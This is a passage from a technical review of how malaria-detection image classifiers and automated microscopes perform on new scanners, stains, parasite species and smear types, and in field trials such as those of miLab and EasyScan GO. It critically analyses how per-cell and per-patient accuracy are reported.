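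*CodaMal* (Dave, de Blegiers and colleagues, 2024) later reached 53.6% on the same test. Its method rewards the network for producing similar internal descriptions of a region under both microscopes. Without that reward, and without any training images from the cheap microscope, its detector scored 49.7%, compared with 17.1% for Faster R-CNN. Most of the improvement must therefore come from the newer detector and the stronger alterations to its training images, such as random scaling and blending pictures together. At 400× the reward mattered more, raising the score from 40.5% to 48.7%.

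This is some of the best evidence that a detector can become more robust without any images from the new device. However, the evidence comes from one new microscope and the same set of slides, not from a new hospital. At 1,000× the adapted detector still found only 46% of the infected cells.

### Correcting the colours

Stain normalisation is another way to avoid collecting local labels. Software recolours each new image to resemble the training images, or separates the dyes and gives the detector only the amount of each. How well this corrects for differences in staining depends heavily on the method.

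Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Stain Normalization for Cross-Domain Medical Histology*, compared six methods of stain normalisation. They trained a detector on 24,720 thin-smear images with May Grünwald-Giemsa stain and tested it on 264 images from a different scanner. Mean average precision was 91.0% without normalisation. It fell to 72.0% with Macenko's method, a standard technique that separates the dyes. Their own method, which is trained together with the detector, raised it to 95.1%, and the other four gave 81.7% to 92.1%. The score is an average over red cells, white cells, platelets and parasites, so it doesn't show how well the detector found parasites with each method.

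The same team also tested a network that identifies the life stage of single *P. falciparum* parasites on images from unfamiliar scanners. It was right 21% of the time without normalisation, barely better than guessing among six stages, and 49% of the time with the new method. Five of the six methods helped. Macenko's method needs a reference image to match, and Xu and colleagues picked one at random, so choosing it carefully might have improved the results. A clinic that adds normalisation should first test it on its own labelled images, because a poor match can reduce accuracy more than the original difference in colour.

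Programs that do not learn from labels need local adjustment too. *MalariAI* reports that its label-free cell finder needed different settings for MP-IDB than for BBBC041. Igwezeke and colleagues recovered some of the performance lost at a new site by discouraging overconfidence during training, but their test changed the type of smear as well as the site.

### Tests drawn from a pool of collections

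Combining many collections might solve the problem, because a network trained on images from several continents has seen many stains and microscopes. Ahmed's conference poster, *Deep Learning for Automated Malaria Parasite Detection*, described in its subtitle as a cross-dataset validation study, combined six collections into 37,933 images and reported 95.85% accuracy.

Ahmed divided the pooled images at random into 70% for training, 15% for validation (choosing settings) and 15% for testing. No collection was reserved for testing, so the 5,691 test images come from the same six sources as the training images. Ahmed cites the identical accuracy on the validation and test sets as evidence of robust generalisation, but two random samples from one pool should give similar results whether or not the network works on images from other sources. The poster also doesn't mention keeping each patient's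 images within a single set.

Ahmed gives one pooled score for a single network. That score can't show whether the varied training helped at new places, because the test includes no new place. It also can't show whether local images helped at their own sites, because that requires a score for each site with and without its images.

The largest collection can also dominate that figure. If the poster's "NIH" images are the usual 27,558 cells, they make up 73% of the pool. MP-IDB has only 229 images, about 34 of which would be in the test set. Getting all of those wrong would lower the figure by just 0.6 points.

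Pooling the datasets creates a new shortcut. Every MP-IDB image contains a parasite, so a network that recognises images from the Lausanne microscope can label them all infected without detecting a parasite. Guillon's site check suggests that recognising the source is easy, and here the sources also differ visibly, since one shows single cells on a black background and the other shows whole microscope views. If the pool is split at random, both sources appear in the training and test sets, so the shortcut also raises the test accuracy.

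Keeping patients separate between training and test sets does not stop a network from using an image's source as a clue to the species. *Deep Learning-Based Malaria Parasite Image Classification on Real Microscopy Data* (Branda, Andriani and colleagues, 2026) combined images from an Italian hospital with a public collection to train networks that identify the species, and grouped the images by slide to limit leakage. The best network reached 96.9% in cross-validation on the combined images. If some species came mostly from one source, part of that score could reflect recognising the source.

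Ahmed could have used the same images to test how well the detector works in new places by training on five collections, testing on the sixth, and repeating this until each had been left out once. Comparing those six scores with the scores of networks trained on the same number of images from a single collection would show whether variety in the training images itself helps.

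## Transfer to another parasite species or another kind of smear

Guillon and colleagues compared hospitals that all photographed thin smears with a phone at the same magnification. In 2026, three teams tested their networks on images that differed more, showing another parasite species, another kind of smear, or both. None of the networks had been trained on the new images, and all the scores fell steeply.

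In the first four tests in the table, the laboratory, stain batch, microscope and camera also changed. In the fifth, Hou and colleagues used the same Chittagong cells but degraded the images with software.

| Test | Species | Smear | What one image shows | What counts as positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues, NIH cell dataset to BBBC041 | *P. falciparum* to *P. vivax* | Thin | One cell, perhaps cut out differently | Parasitized cell |
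| Igwezeke and colleagues, NIH cell dataset to Lacuna | *P. falciparum* to unstated | Thin to mostly thick | One cell, then a whole view | Parasitized cell, then a view with parasites |
| Igwezeke and colleagues, BBBC041 to Lacuna | *P. vivax* to unstated | Thin to mostly thick | Whole view | Infected cell, then a parasite without a cell |
| Apurba and colleagues, BBBC041 to MP-IDB | *P. vivax* to four species, mostly *P. falciparum* | Thin | Whole view, with smaller cells | Infected cell |
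| Hou and colleagues, simulated damage | *P. falciparum* | Thin | One cell | Parasitized cell |

### From *P. falciparum* cells to *P. vivax* cells

Hou's team trained MalariaNet, a tiny network, on the NIH cell dataset and tested it on 2,452 parasitized and 3,000 uninfected cells from BBBC041. BBBC041 has exactly 2,452 clearly infected cells, so the team probably used them all and left out the "difficult" ones.

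MalariaNet found 96.3% of the parasitized cells, but its specificity was only 37.2%. It missed 90 parasitized cells and raised 1,884 false alarms. In the full BBBC041 dataset, about 2.9% of cells are parasitized. At that proportion, the same rates would produce 22 false alarms for every parasitized cell found.

Hou and colleagues attribute the fall to the change of species, stain and scanner. The species cannot have directly caused the false alarms, though, because they occurred on uninfected cells. Something else about the BBBC041 images must make the network classify these cells as "parasitized". It could be the colour of the stain, the optics or the way the team cut out the cells. Software cut out the NIH cells along their outlines, leaving a nearly black background, whereas BBBC041 has rectangular boxes that include some of the surroundings. The paper mentions only "extracted cells",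 so it is unclear whether the team blackened the area around the cell in each box.

MalariaNet called 78% of all the cells parasitized, so its high sensitivity is not good evidence that it recognises *P. vivax* either. The AUC, which does not depend on the threshold, was 0.83, compared with about 0.994 in Chittagong after the same kind of training. The network still ranked most parasitized cells above most uninfected ones, but the threshold was wrong for these images. If the scores of both classes follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.83 would allow an accuracy of about 75% at the best threshold, compared with the measured 63.8%. A clinic would need labelled cells from its own slides to find that threshold.

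The other networks in the same test had similar trouble:

| Network | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SingleStream | 97.6% | 8.3% | 48.4% | 0.539 |
| Tiny-MobileNetV2 | 97.8% | 28.7% | 59.7% | 0.850 |
| MalariaNet | 96.3% | 37.2% | 63.8% | 0.830 |
| MalariaNet without its stain-colour stream | 88.4% | 62.3% | 74.0% | 0.873 |

Tiny-MobileNetV2 ranked the cells slightly better than MalariaNet, but its accuracy was lower because it classified even more cells as parasitized. Only SingleStream had lost almost all ability to tell the classes apart, so no threshold would make it accurate.

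MalariaNet raised 1,884 false alarms and missed 90 parasitized cells. Without its stain-colour stream, it raised about 1,130 false alarms and missed about 280 parasitized cells. The stream starts from fixed colour weights, which Hou and colleagues suspect match the stain in Chittagong too closely. This is plausible, and if so, colour is one cause of the false alarms. But the team trained all four networks on a random cell split, and it rightly does not rank the designs on this test.

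### A gain that depended on the patients

When the team instead trained MalariaNet on data split by patient, its accuracy on BBBC041 averaged 53.2%, with a standard deviation of 5.2 points over three runs. Labelling every cell uninfected would give an accuracy of 55.0%. The team published no sensitivity or specificity for this version, so the 37.2% figure applies only to the version trained on a random cell split.

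The changed final layer that Hou and colleagues later withdrew was meant for exactly this kind of test. By the last layer, the network has reduced each cell to a list of 64 numbers. An ordinary final layer multiplies them by weights and adds up the results. The changed layer treats the list as an arrow and considers only its direction:

score for a class = s × cos(angle between the cell's arrow and the class's arrow)

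Here *s* is a single number that the network learns, along with the arrow for each class. The idea is that a new stain or camera might scale all 64 numbers but leave their direction much the same.

After training on a random cell split, the new layer raised accuracy on BBBC041 by 7.0 points, from 63.8% to 70.8%. After patient-separated training, it raised accuracy by only 1.8 points, to 55.0%, the same as calling every cell uninfected. Accuracy varied by about 5.5 points between runs, and in one of the three runs the new layer did worse than the old one.

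The 7.0-point difference must come from the training. The team calls it an artefact of leakage, but acknowledges that nothing could leak into this test, because BBBC041 contains no slides from Chittagong. With a random cell split, every run trains on cells from all 200 people, so the three runs are nearly repeats of one another, and the new layer's accuracy varied by only 1.5 points between them. When the split is by patient, each run trains on a different set of about 140 people. Accuracy varied much more between these runs, which suggests that the result depends heavily on which people are in the training set. Training on fewer people may also explain part of the ten-point fall in MalariaNet's accuracy.

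Three runs are too few to conclude that the layer doesn't help. If we treat the runs as independent, a 95% interval for the 1.8-point gain goes from about −11 to +14 points. Still, the first experiment made the gain look far more certain than it was.

### From single cells to whole thick-smear views

For *MORPHA*, Igwezeke and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on the NIH cell dataset. Its F1 was 0.974 on held-out cells from that dataset but 0.578 on 2,432 of the Lacuna field images.

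The team had given whole microscope views to a single-cell classifier. According to *Investigating White Blood Cells as a Source of False-Positive Malaria Parasite Detection* (2026), the Lacuna images are 2,048 pixels square and show Giemsa-stained thick smears. A held-out set of 412 of them contains 2,374 marked parasites, almost six per view. The ResNet-50 takes images of 224 × 224 pixels. In a single-cell image of that size, a ring is about 45 pixels wide. *Deep Learning for Smartphone-Based Malaria Parasite Detection in Thick Blood Smears* reports that parasites in the Chittagong thick smears have an average radius of 22 pixels in photographs of 3,024 × 4,032 pixels. Shrinking such a photograph to 224 pixels would leave them two or three pixels wide.

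If the parasites in Lacuna's images are of similar size, shrinking the images probably erased many of them. The fall in F1 may therefore be due more to shrinking than to thick smears. Cutting each view into tiles, as Shewajo and Fante did, would have been an easy way to test this.

The network's mean confidence hardly changed, at 0.947 on Lacuna, although most of its calls there may have been wrong. Igwezeke and colleagues measured an expected calibration error of 0.483. This measure sorts the calls into 15 bands by confidence and averages the gap between the confidence and the share of correct calls in each band. If the network was overconfident in every band, its accuracy was 0.947 − 0.483, or about 46%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

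The team then tried several changes to the training, with these results:

| Training | F1, NIH cells | F1, Lacuna | Calibration error, NIH cells | Calibration error, Lacuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.974 | 0.578 | 0.017 | 0.483 |
| Morphology constraint | 0.973 | 0.699 | 0.008 | 0.352 |
| Same constraint with random values | 0.977 | 0.681 | 0.007 | 0.297 |
| Confidence penalty | 0.974 | 0.740 | 0.003 | 0.253 |
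| Label smoothing | 0.969 | 0.757 | 0.037 | 0.200 |

The morphology constraint is the team's own method. It is supposed to bring in knowledge of what infected cells look like, including their size and shape. For single cells, however, it uses only the average brightness of the image. During training it penalises the network for calling an image parasitized when its brightness is far from the average for every parasite stage in BBBC041:

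penalty = probability of "parasitized" × ((brightness − stage average) / stage standard deviation)², for the nearest stage

Brightness is a poor way to distinguish the cells, since the stage averages lie between 0.51 and 0.59 and uninfected red cells average 0.53. The version with random values instead of measured ones achieved 85% of the gain in F1. Igwezeke and colleagues take the remaining F1 gain of 0.018 as evidence that the measurements matter, but they ran each condition only once, and a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

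They tried three values for the constraint's weight and compared the results on Lacuna, so the 0.699 was measured on images already used to choose the weight. With the smallest weight, which should hardly affect training, F1 on Lacuna was 0.487, well below the 0.578 without any constraint. If that drop is due to chance, most of the differences in the table could be too.

The gain may also have come from flagging more views as positive. If F1 refers to the positive class and both networks were overconfident throughout, the published figures imply that the constraint raised correctly flagged views from about 890 to 1,260 and cut correctly cleared views from about 240 to 90. At least 1,260 of the 2,432 views would then contain parasites, so a program that called every view positive would have an F1 of at least 0.68. The paper does not give the share of positive views, which is needed to tell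 how much better any of these networks is than that program.

Label smoothing trains the network towards a score slightly below 1 for the correct class, and the confidence penalty penalises very confident outputs. Both are standard techniques that use no knowledge of malaria. They did better on Lacuna than the constraint, even though Igwezeke and colleagues had tuned only the constraint. They recommend trying the standard techniques first.

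### Confidence on unfamiliar images

Good calibration on NIH cells did not predict good calibration on Lacuna. Label smoothing had the largest calibration error of the five on NIH cells and the smallest on Lacuna. Calibration can also worsen on new data in other kinds of medical imaging. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026), a review, reports a median error of 0.08 on internal tests and 0.17 after a change such as a different scanner. An error of 0.48 is much larger than either median. *A Leakage-Aware Comparative Benchmark of Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Transformer Models* (2026), on leukaemia cells, warns that a network with good calibration on development data may lose it on another group of patients.

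A clinic that accepted the detector's confident predictions and sent only the doubtful ones to a microscopist would miss most of the mistakes, because mean confidence was near 0.95 while accuracy was near 46%.

The detector that Guillon's team moved between hospitals gave lower confidence scores on new images, which is the safer way to fail. Part of the reason may be that a detector can give every box a low score, whereas a classifier's two scores must add up to 1, so they cannot both be low even when the image shows no cells.

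### A detector that drew almost no boxes

Igwezeke and colleagues also trained a detector on BBBC041 to box parasites and name their stage. Its average precision for trophozoites was 0.832 on BBBC041 and 0.000 on Lacuna. It made 375 predictions on the Lacuna images, which have 14,409 labelled boxes, and only two predictions overlapped a labelled box by half or more. A detector trained on Lacuna had an average precision of 0.689 for trophozoites, so the parasites in these images are detectable.

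The overlap rule is especially strict here because BBBC041's boxes enclose whole infected cells, and a thick smear has no intact red cells to enclose. A box centred exactly on a parasite but twice as wide and twice as high as the label would have an overlap of only 25% and would count as wrong. But even if all 375 predictions had been correct, the detector would have found less than 3% of the parasites.

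Igwezeke and colleagues conclude that thin-smear training does not carry over to thick-smear detection, but a change of scale may account for much of their detector's failure on Lacuna. The same detector also failed on 9,645 parasitized cells from the NIH cell dataset, assigning a parasite stage to only 17 and labelling nearly all the others as plain red cells. Those cells come from thin smears, so the kind of smear cannot explain that failure. The team attributes it to framing, because the detector had trained on views of 50 to 200 cells and each NIH image shows one cell filling the frame.

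Detectors can also fail when the training and test images are both mainly thick smears. In *Detection versus Instance Segmentation for Multi-Species Malaria Diagnosis*, Issah, Seidu and Mukamakuza (2026) trained a detector on 2,739 thick-smear images from Rwanda, where its mean average precision was 88.8%. Its performance fell by more than 80% on Lacuna and on FASTMAL, a Nigerian collection. Issah's team says the Lacuna images come from Ghana, but Zindi's *Lacuna Malaria Detection Challenge* (2024) links them to Uganda, so Issah's team may have used a different set from Igwezeke's.

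Issah and colleagues then corrected the stain and scale of the new images, using white blood cells as the reference. Detection of white blood cells improved by up to 45% on Lacuna, but detection of *P. falciparum* stayed very poor on both collections, so differences in average colour and scale evidently don't fully explain the failure. Adding a high-resolution layer for tiny parasites raised the score on the Rwandan images and lowered it elsewhere. The team suspects that the layer had fitted details specific to the Rwandan images.

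Some detectors remain accurate on a new collection of images. Sukumarran and colleagues (2024) report a mean average precision of 89% for YOLOv4 on their own thin smears and 90% on an independent set. YOLOv5 scored higher on their own smears, at 96%, but they found YOLOv4 more robust across datasets. This result gives reason to doubt that the best detector in one laboratory will be the best in another.

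### Cells lost before classification

*MalariAI* first finds cells without labels, then classifies them. Apurba and colleagues developed it on BBBC041 and ran it unchanged on MP-IDB. They mistakenly believed that BBBC041 shows *P. falciparum*, so they did not realise that 90% of the infected cells in MP-IDB belonged to a species the classifier had never trained on.

It is unclear which copy of MP-IDB they used. They report 209 images, 1,407 infected cells and 17 patients, whereas the dataset's makers report 229 images and 840 parasites and do not give the number of patients.

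On MP-IDB, the first step matched only 18 of the 1,407 infected cells (1.3%), compared with about two thirds of all cells on BBBC041. Hardly any infected cells reached the classifier in a usable form, so the test gives almost no evidence about whether the classifier can recognise another species. Infected cells also cover much less of each image in MP-IDB, 0.08% on average compared with 0.88% in BBBC041.

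Apurba and colleagues then changed the first step by evening out the local contrast and adjusting the minimum distance between cell centres to the image resolution. The share of infected cells found rose to 20.7%, but on BBBC041 the share of all cells found fell from 66.9% to 41.6%. They conclude that contrast had been the problem, but because they changed both settings together, the experiment cannot separate the effect of contrast from that of scale.

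After the change, the results varied greatly by species:

| Species | Infected cells | Found by the changed first step |
|---|---|---|
| *P. malariae* | 43 | 86.0% |
| *P. ovale* | 33 | 60.6% |
| *P. vivax* | 64 | 32.8% |
| *P. falciparum* | 1,267 | 16.8% |

The team attributes this to cells with *P. malariae* or *P. ovale* being larger and having clearer edges. Size alone does not explain the result, because *P. vivax* has larger boxes than *P. ovale* and the system found fewer of them. The boxes may be part of the cause. Those for *P. vivax* have about 3.4 times the area of those for *P. falciparum*, but in BBBC041 cells with *P. vivax* trophozoites are only about 1.5 times as large as uninfected cells. Some *P. falciparum* boxes may therefore enclose only the parasite, in which case finding the whole cell would count as a miss.

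### Damaging the image and nothing else

For the simulated test, Hou and colleagues split the data by patient, trained eight networks, and tested them on images from new Chittagong patients at six levels of damage. The damage included colour casts, noise, blur and low resolution, and each kind was more likely to be applied to an image at higher levels. Species, labels and cropping stayed the same.

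At the heaviest level of image degradation, MalariaNet's accuracy fell from 95.6% to 73.8%. ResNet-18 lost the least, 19 points, and MobileNetV3-Small lost the most, 34 points. Poor image quality can therefore greatly reduce accuracy even when the species and hospital stay the same.

MalariaNet lost 22 points in this test and 42 on BBBC041, but the 20-point difference does not measure the effect of changing species. The heaviest damage level is arbitrary, and Hou and colleagues did not match it to BBBC041, whose images may be perfectly sharp. A simulated colour cast also does not reproduce another laboratory's stain. The team published only accuracy, and only for all kinds of damage together, so the test does not show whether blur matters more than colour or whether either one produces false positives.

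### False alarms in one test, missed parasites in another

A two-class classifier labels every image as parasitized or uninfected, depending on whether its score crosses a threshold. If a new stain or background raises all the scores, uninfected cells cross the threshold and become false alarms, as happened on BBBC041. If the scores fall, parasitized cells are missed. If the two classes become harder to tell apart, both kinds of error become more common, as happened with MalariaNet on the *P. falciparum* cells from Lausanne. The outcome depends on whether the unfamiliar feature resembles something that separated the classes in training.

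A detector has to locate parasites itself, by finding objects that resemble those it was trained on. It therefore tends to miss parasites of an unfamiliar size or appearance, as happened on Lacuna. *MalariAI* failed to find its cells at the equivalent step. Detectors can also raise false alarms when stain or debris on the new slides looks like a parasite, as Guillon's detector did at Hospital C.

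Among these designs, only the simulated damage isolates the effect of a single cause, image quality. None measures the effect of species or smear type, but a team could measure both with existing collections. All the MP-IDB images come from one hospital and one microscope, so a team could train a detector on the 122 images of *P. falciparum* and test it on the 41 of *P. vivax*. Each slide in the National Library of Medicine's Sudan collection has a thick and a thin smear from the same patient, so a team could train a detector on thin smears from some patients and compare its results on both types of smear from the others. They could compare only parasite counts, because the collection does not mark where the parasites are.

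## Accuracy for whole patients in clinics and field studies

To diagnose a person, a program has to combine its results for thousands of cells into one answer, so small error rates per cell add up. When Rajaraman and colleagues used separate patients for training and testing in 2018, their best network had a specificity of 97.2% and a sensitivity of 94.7% per cell. In 5,000 cells from a healthy person, it would wrongly flag about 140 (5,000 × 0.028). If parasites infected 0.1% of a patient's red cells, only 5 of 5,000 cells would be infected, and the network would flag nearly all of those along with about 140 uninfected cells.

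The clinic would therefore see about 140 flagged cells for the healthy person and 145 for the infected one. Even if false alarms occurred at random, a healthy person's count would typically vary by about 12 either way, so a difference of 5 is almost no evidence of infection. An infection level of 0.1% corresponds to 5,000 parasites per microlitre, fifty times the density that Delahunt and colleagues say a clinic needs to detect.

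### Thresholds for a patient and the limit of detection

The usual remedy is to classify a patient as infected only if the number of flagged cells in the whole sample exceeds a second threshold. If the network above examined 5,000 cells, a threshold of about 160 flagged cells would correctly classify 95% of healthy people as uninfected. A patient would then need parasites in about 0.9% of red cells, or roughly 45,000 per microlitre, to be detected 95% of the time.

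A test's limit of detection is the lowest parasite density at which it finds nearly all infections (often defined as 95%). The limit means little without the test's specificity, because lowering the threshold for calling a patient infected improves the limit but also leads to more healthy people being misdiagnosed.

Reading more cells lowers the limit of detection only if the false-alarm rate is the same on every slide. With 200,000 cells, the same calculation gives a limit of about 6,600 parasites per microlitre. But if debris raises the false-alarm rate on one healthy person's slide from 2.8% to 3.8%, the extra flagged cells look like an infection of about 1.1% of red cells, however many cells the program reads. The limit therefore depends on how much the false-alarm rate varies from person to person, which a single accuracy figure for cells does not measure.

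The amount of blood also matters. If parasites are spread evenly through the blood:

chance that the scanned blood contains no parasite = e^(−density × volume)

The miLab, a machine that makes, stains and photographs its own thin smear, normally reads 200,000 red cells. *A digital microscope for the diagnosis of Plasmodium falciparum and Plasmodium vivax* (Ewnetu, Badu and colleagues, 2024) equates this to 0.04 microlitres of blood. At 20 parasites per microlitre, a sample that small has a 45% chance of containing no parasites, in which case no software could find the infection. At 100 per microlitre, the chance is only 2%. EasyScan GO, an automated microscope that reads thick smears, scans 0.125 to 0.75 microlitres.

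### Cell figures in a table about patients

Confusing cells with patients can make a classifier look ready for a clinic. Hou and colleagues took MalariaNet's sensitivity (93.94%) and specificity (97.41%) on single cells and calculated how far a clinic could trust its results where 0.5% to 20% of people have malaria. They used the standard formula:

positive predictive value = sensitivity × prevalence / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

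| People with malaria | Positive predictive value | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 15.4% | 99.97% |
| 1% | 26.8% | 99.94% |
| 5% | 65.6% | 99.67% |
| 10% | 80.1% | 99.31% |
| 20% | 90.1% | 98.5% |

They conclude that the device is useful for triage where malaria is common and that a negative result reliably rules out the disease.

The arithmetic is right, but it combines per-cell sensitivity and specificity with the prevalence among people. As with the 2018 network, a clinic that treated anyone with at least one flagged cell would treat almost everyone. At 10% prevalence, the positive predictive value would then be about 10%, not 80%. A better rule for combining the cell results would give better figures, but Hou and colleagues acknowledge that they did not evaluate one.

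The formula works if every term counts cells. If 0.1% of cells are parasitized, about 3.5% of the cells MalariaNet flags would be parasitized.

Their speed comparison has the same problem. MalariaNet's chip classifies about 74 cells per minute, and they call this far faster than an expert, who needs 20 to 30 minutes per slide. At 74 cells per minute, the chip would take 68 minutes to classify 5,000 cells and about 45 hours to classify the 200,000 that miLab reads.

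### Malaria Screener, from patches to patients

The National Library of Medicine's phone app shows how far a score can fall between the two levels. *Malaria Screener* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2020) reports a test of the app on 2,967 thick-smear images from 200 people in Chittagong, using five-fold cross-validation. The app cuts out a small patch around each candidate parasite and classifies the patch as parasite or background.

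| | Patches | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 96.9% | 78.0% |
| Sensitivity | 90.8% | 79.3% |
| Specificity | 97.4% | 74.0% |

The app was 78% accurate on the 200 people, but 150 of them were infected, so a program that labeled everyone infected would have been 75% accurate. The app missed 31 of the 150 infected people and wrongly flagged 13 of the 50 uninfected people.

The large number of candidate spots in each image probably explains much of the drop. The group's method, described in *Deep Learning for Smartphone-Based Malaria Parasite Detection in Thick Blood Smears*, selects 500 dark spots per image. If the app did the same in this test, a patch specificity of 97.4% would produce about 13 false positives in each image of healthy blood.

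The 2020 paper also repeats the mislabelled "patient-level" accuracy of 95.9% from 2018. That score is for single cells in thin smears, so it is not comparable with the 78.0%.

*Patient-level performance evaluation of a smartphone-based malaria diagnostic application* (Yu, Mohammed and colleagues, 2023) later reported a field study at two rural hospitals in Sudan, on the 190 patients whose slides make up the library's Sudan collection. The researchers used one hospital's slides to choose the patient threshold and tested the app at the other, on 40 patients with *P. falciparum* and 45 without malaria. They excluded the *P. vivax* patients because the app could not yet handle that species.

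Measured against expert microscopy, the app was 74.1% accurate. It found all 40 infected patients but also flagged 22 of the 45 uninfected ones, a specificity of 51.1%. The team attributes the false positives to stain artefacts, which were more common on these slides than in the training images.

The rule for combining detections made the problem worse. The app averaged the confidence of all detections in each image, then averaged those scores across images, ignoring the number of detections. A healthy person with three confident false detections per image could therefore score as high as a patient with three hundred real parasites.

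After the study, the team instead set a limit on the number of detections. Accuracy rose to 91.8%, with a sensitivity of 92.5% and a specificity of 91.1%, although the network had not changed. The paper does not state which slides the team used to choose this limit. If the slides came from the same 85 patients, 91.8% overstates the accuracy to expect at a new hospital, and 74.1% is the better guide.

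The team also ran a newer program, PVF-Net, on the images from both hospitals. They had trained it and set its thresholds entirely on images from Bangladesh, so this was a full external test. It classified 157 of 189 patients correctly (83.1%), with a sensitivity of 86.9% and a specificity of 78.9%. It detected infection in all 51 patients with more than 10,000 parasites per microlitre, 31 of the 40 with 1,000 to 10,000, and four of the eight with fewer. Malaria Screener's perfect sensitivity is weak evidence that it can detect infections with few parasites, because only one of the 40 infected patients it was tested on had fewer than 1,000 per microlitre.

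### EasyScan GO in eleven countries

EasyScan GO photographs 144 fields of a thick smear at several focal depths. Its software picks out candidate objects, classifies them with a convolutional network and divides the number of suspected parasites by the number of white blood cells. It reports the patient as infected if the result exceeds a "noise threshold", which allows for the number of objects expected to be mistaken for parasites on an ordinary slide.

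In a development test on 195 patients, an earlier version of the software had a detection limit of about 100 parasites per microlitre at 90% specificity. Horning, Delahunt and colleagues (2021), in *Performance of a fully-automated system on a WHO malaria microscopy evaluation slide set*, then ran the device on the 55 slides that WHO uses to examine microscopists. It correctly judged whether parasites were present 94.3% of the time, which meets the standard for WHO's top grade in detection.

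The largest field test, *Field evaluation of the diagnostic performance of EasyScan GO* (Das, Vongpromek and colleagues, 2022), used the same software version. It compared the device with expert microscopists on 2,250 slides collected at 11 sites in 11 countries across Africa, Asia and South America. The device gave a valid result for 2,152 slides. Its sensitivity was 91.1% and its specificity 75.6%. Its overall accuracy was 82.3%, twelve percentage points below its result on the WHO slides.

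The developers had set the noise threshold to give a specificity of 90% at the sites that supplied training slides. None of the 11 sites in Das's study had supplied any, and the device wrongly diagnosed malaria in 24% of uninfected people there instead of the intended 10%. Guillon's detector also raised false alarms on images of uninfected blood from a new hospital, but in Das's study each false alarm was a wrong diagnosis for a patient.

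Poor slides caused much of the loss. Das and colleagues divided the sites by the quality of their smears and staining:

| | Slides with a valid result | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better sites | 1,464 | 89.1% | 85.1% |
| Poorer sites | 688 | 94.2% | 51.5% |

Debris on the poorer slides often raised the count above the noise threshold. This also increased sensitivity, because stain specks caused some infected patients to test positive. Human experts read the same slides without difficulty, so an automated microscope needs better slides than a person does.

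Sensitivity was 57% among the 102 infected patients with fewer than 200 parasites per microlitre, 90% among those with 200 to 2,000, and at least 94% among those with more. In their discussion, Das and colleagues give 40% for the lowest group, apparently for the better slides alone. If so, artefacts also account for part of the 57%.

These figures are calculated per patient slide, so they can be used in Hou and colleagues' formula for positive predictive value. If 10% of the people tested have malaria, EasyScan GO's positive predictive value would be about 29%, or about 40% with good slides. Hou and colleagues' table lists 80% at the same prevalence.

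Earlier versions had mixed results. Das and colleagues report 89% sensitivity and 97% specificity against expert microscopy in Thailand and Indonesia, where the developers had also tested a previous model. In Peru, sensitivity was 72% and specificity was 85% against PCR.

### miLab with and without a human check

The miLab makes its own smear from a drop of blood, which avoids some of the problems with slides. It takes about 20 minutes and displays the suspected cells so that an operator can correct the result.

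In *Diagnostic accuracy of an automated microscope solution (miLab™) in detecting malaria parasites*, Hamid, Mohamed and colleagues (2024) tested the device on 190 patients in Sudan, with PCR as the reference standard. Without human review, its sensitivity was 91.1% and its specificity 66.7%, because it flagged 26 of 78 uninfected people. After a person checked the images and corrected the results, sensitivity was 90.2% and specificity 96.2%. A clinic with no one able to make these corrections should expect the figures without review.

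These were almost certainly the same patients that Yu and colleagues tested in Sudan, which allows a rare direct comparison. Both studies included 190 people from the same two hospitals, and the published figures of both imply that 78 were negative by PCR. Against PCR, PVF-Net had a sensitivity of 81.1% and a specificity of 80.8%. It missed more infections than the unaided miLab but gave fewer false positives.

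Ewnetu and colleagues tested miLab on 659 people with suspected malaria in Gondar, Ethiopia, and 991 in Ghana, comparing its results with a quantitative PCR test that also measures parasite density. For *P. falciparum*, they report a specificity of 94.0% and a sensitivity of 94.3% for infections above 200 parasites per microlitre. Lowering the cut-off to 20 reduced sensitivity to 83.0%. Based on the published counts, the device found 28 of the 79 infections (35%) between the two cut-offs.

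In Ethiopia, PCR found malaria parasites of either species in 495 people, and miLab missed 233 of them. Its sensitivity for infections with either species at any density was therefore 53%, compared with 41% for local microscopists. For *P. falciparum* above 200 parasites per microlitre, miLab's sensitivity was 98%. The operators knew the microscopy and rapid-test results when they used the device, which could have influenced any corrections they made.

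The Ethiopian results also show why better software can't simply lower the threshold. The device reported *P. falciparum* in 23 people who were negative by PCR, each time after finding one to five suspected parasites. Requiring at least six would have made all 23 results negative. But the device scanned 0.04 microlitres of blood, so even if the software recognised every parasite, the blood would need to contain about 260 parasites per microlitre for the scan to include at least six 95% of the time.

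Two further trials appeared in early 2026. One of them, *Evaluating the diagnostic performance of miLab™ for detection of malaria parasites* (Addae, Awortwe-Quaicoe and colleagues, 2026), tested 300 people with fever in Kumasi, Ghana. Against PCR, miLab had a sensitivity of 94.2% and a specificity of 99.0%. It missed six infections. Four had fewer than 200 parasites per microlitre, but one had 12,760, so low density does not explain every miss.

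It is unclear how much human help contributed to those figures. The methods section describes experts confirming results on the device's viewer, but according to the discussion, operators had little chance to correct the software. In Sudan, such corrections raised specificity by 30 percentage points.

Addae and colleagues also put miLab's detection threshold at 9 parasites per microlitre, apparently the lowest density the device reported for any positive patient. A limit of detection is a density at which the device finds nearly all infections, and the lowest positive result doesn't establish that. The figure also conflicts with their own formula, which gives 25 parasites per microlitre for even one infected cell among 200,000.

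The other trial took place at Spain's national malaria reference laboratory in Madrid, which tests travellers and migrants. In *Automated microscopy for malaria diagnosis in a reference laboratory in nonendemic settings* (2026), Martín-Ramírez, Lanza-Suárez and colleagues report running 400 samples through miLab. Fifty produced an error or an incomplete result, perhaps because some blood had spent days in transit. The device marked another 63 "review needed", and an expert decided the results for those. Martín-Ramírez and colleagues nevertheless conclude that miLab works without the need for expert microscopists.

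Measured against PCR, the device had a sensitivity of 62.8% and a specificity of 95.4%. These figures leave out 50 samples for which the device gave no result, 44 of which were infected. If those 44 count as missed, the device found 54% of infections.

### AIDMAN, iMAGING and the results side by side

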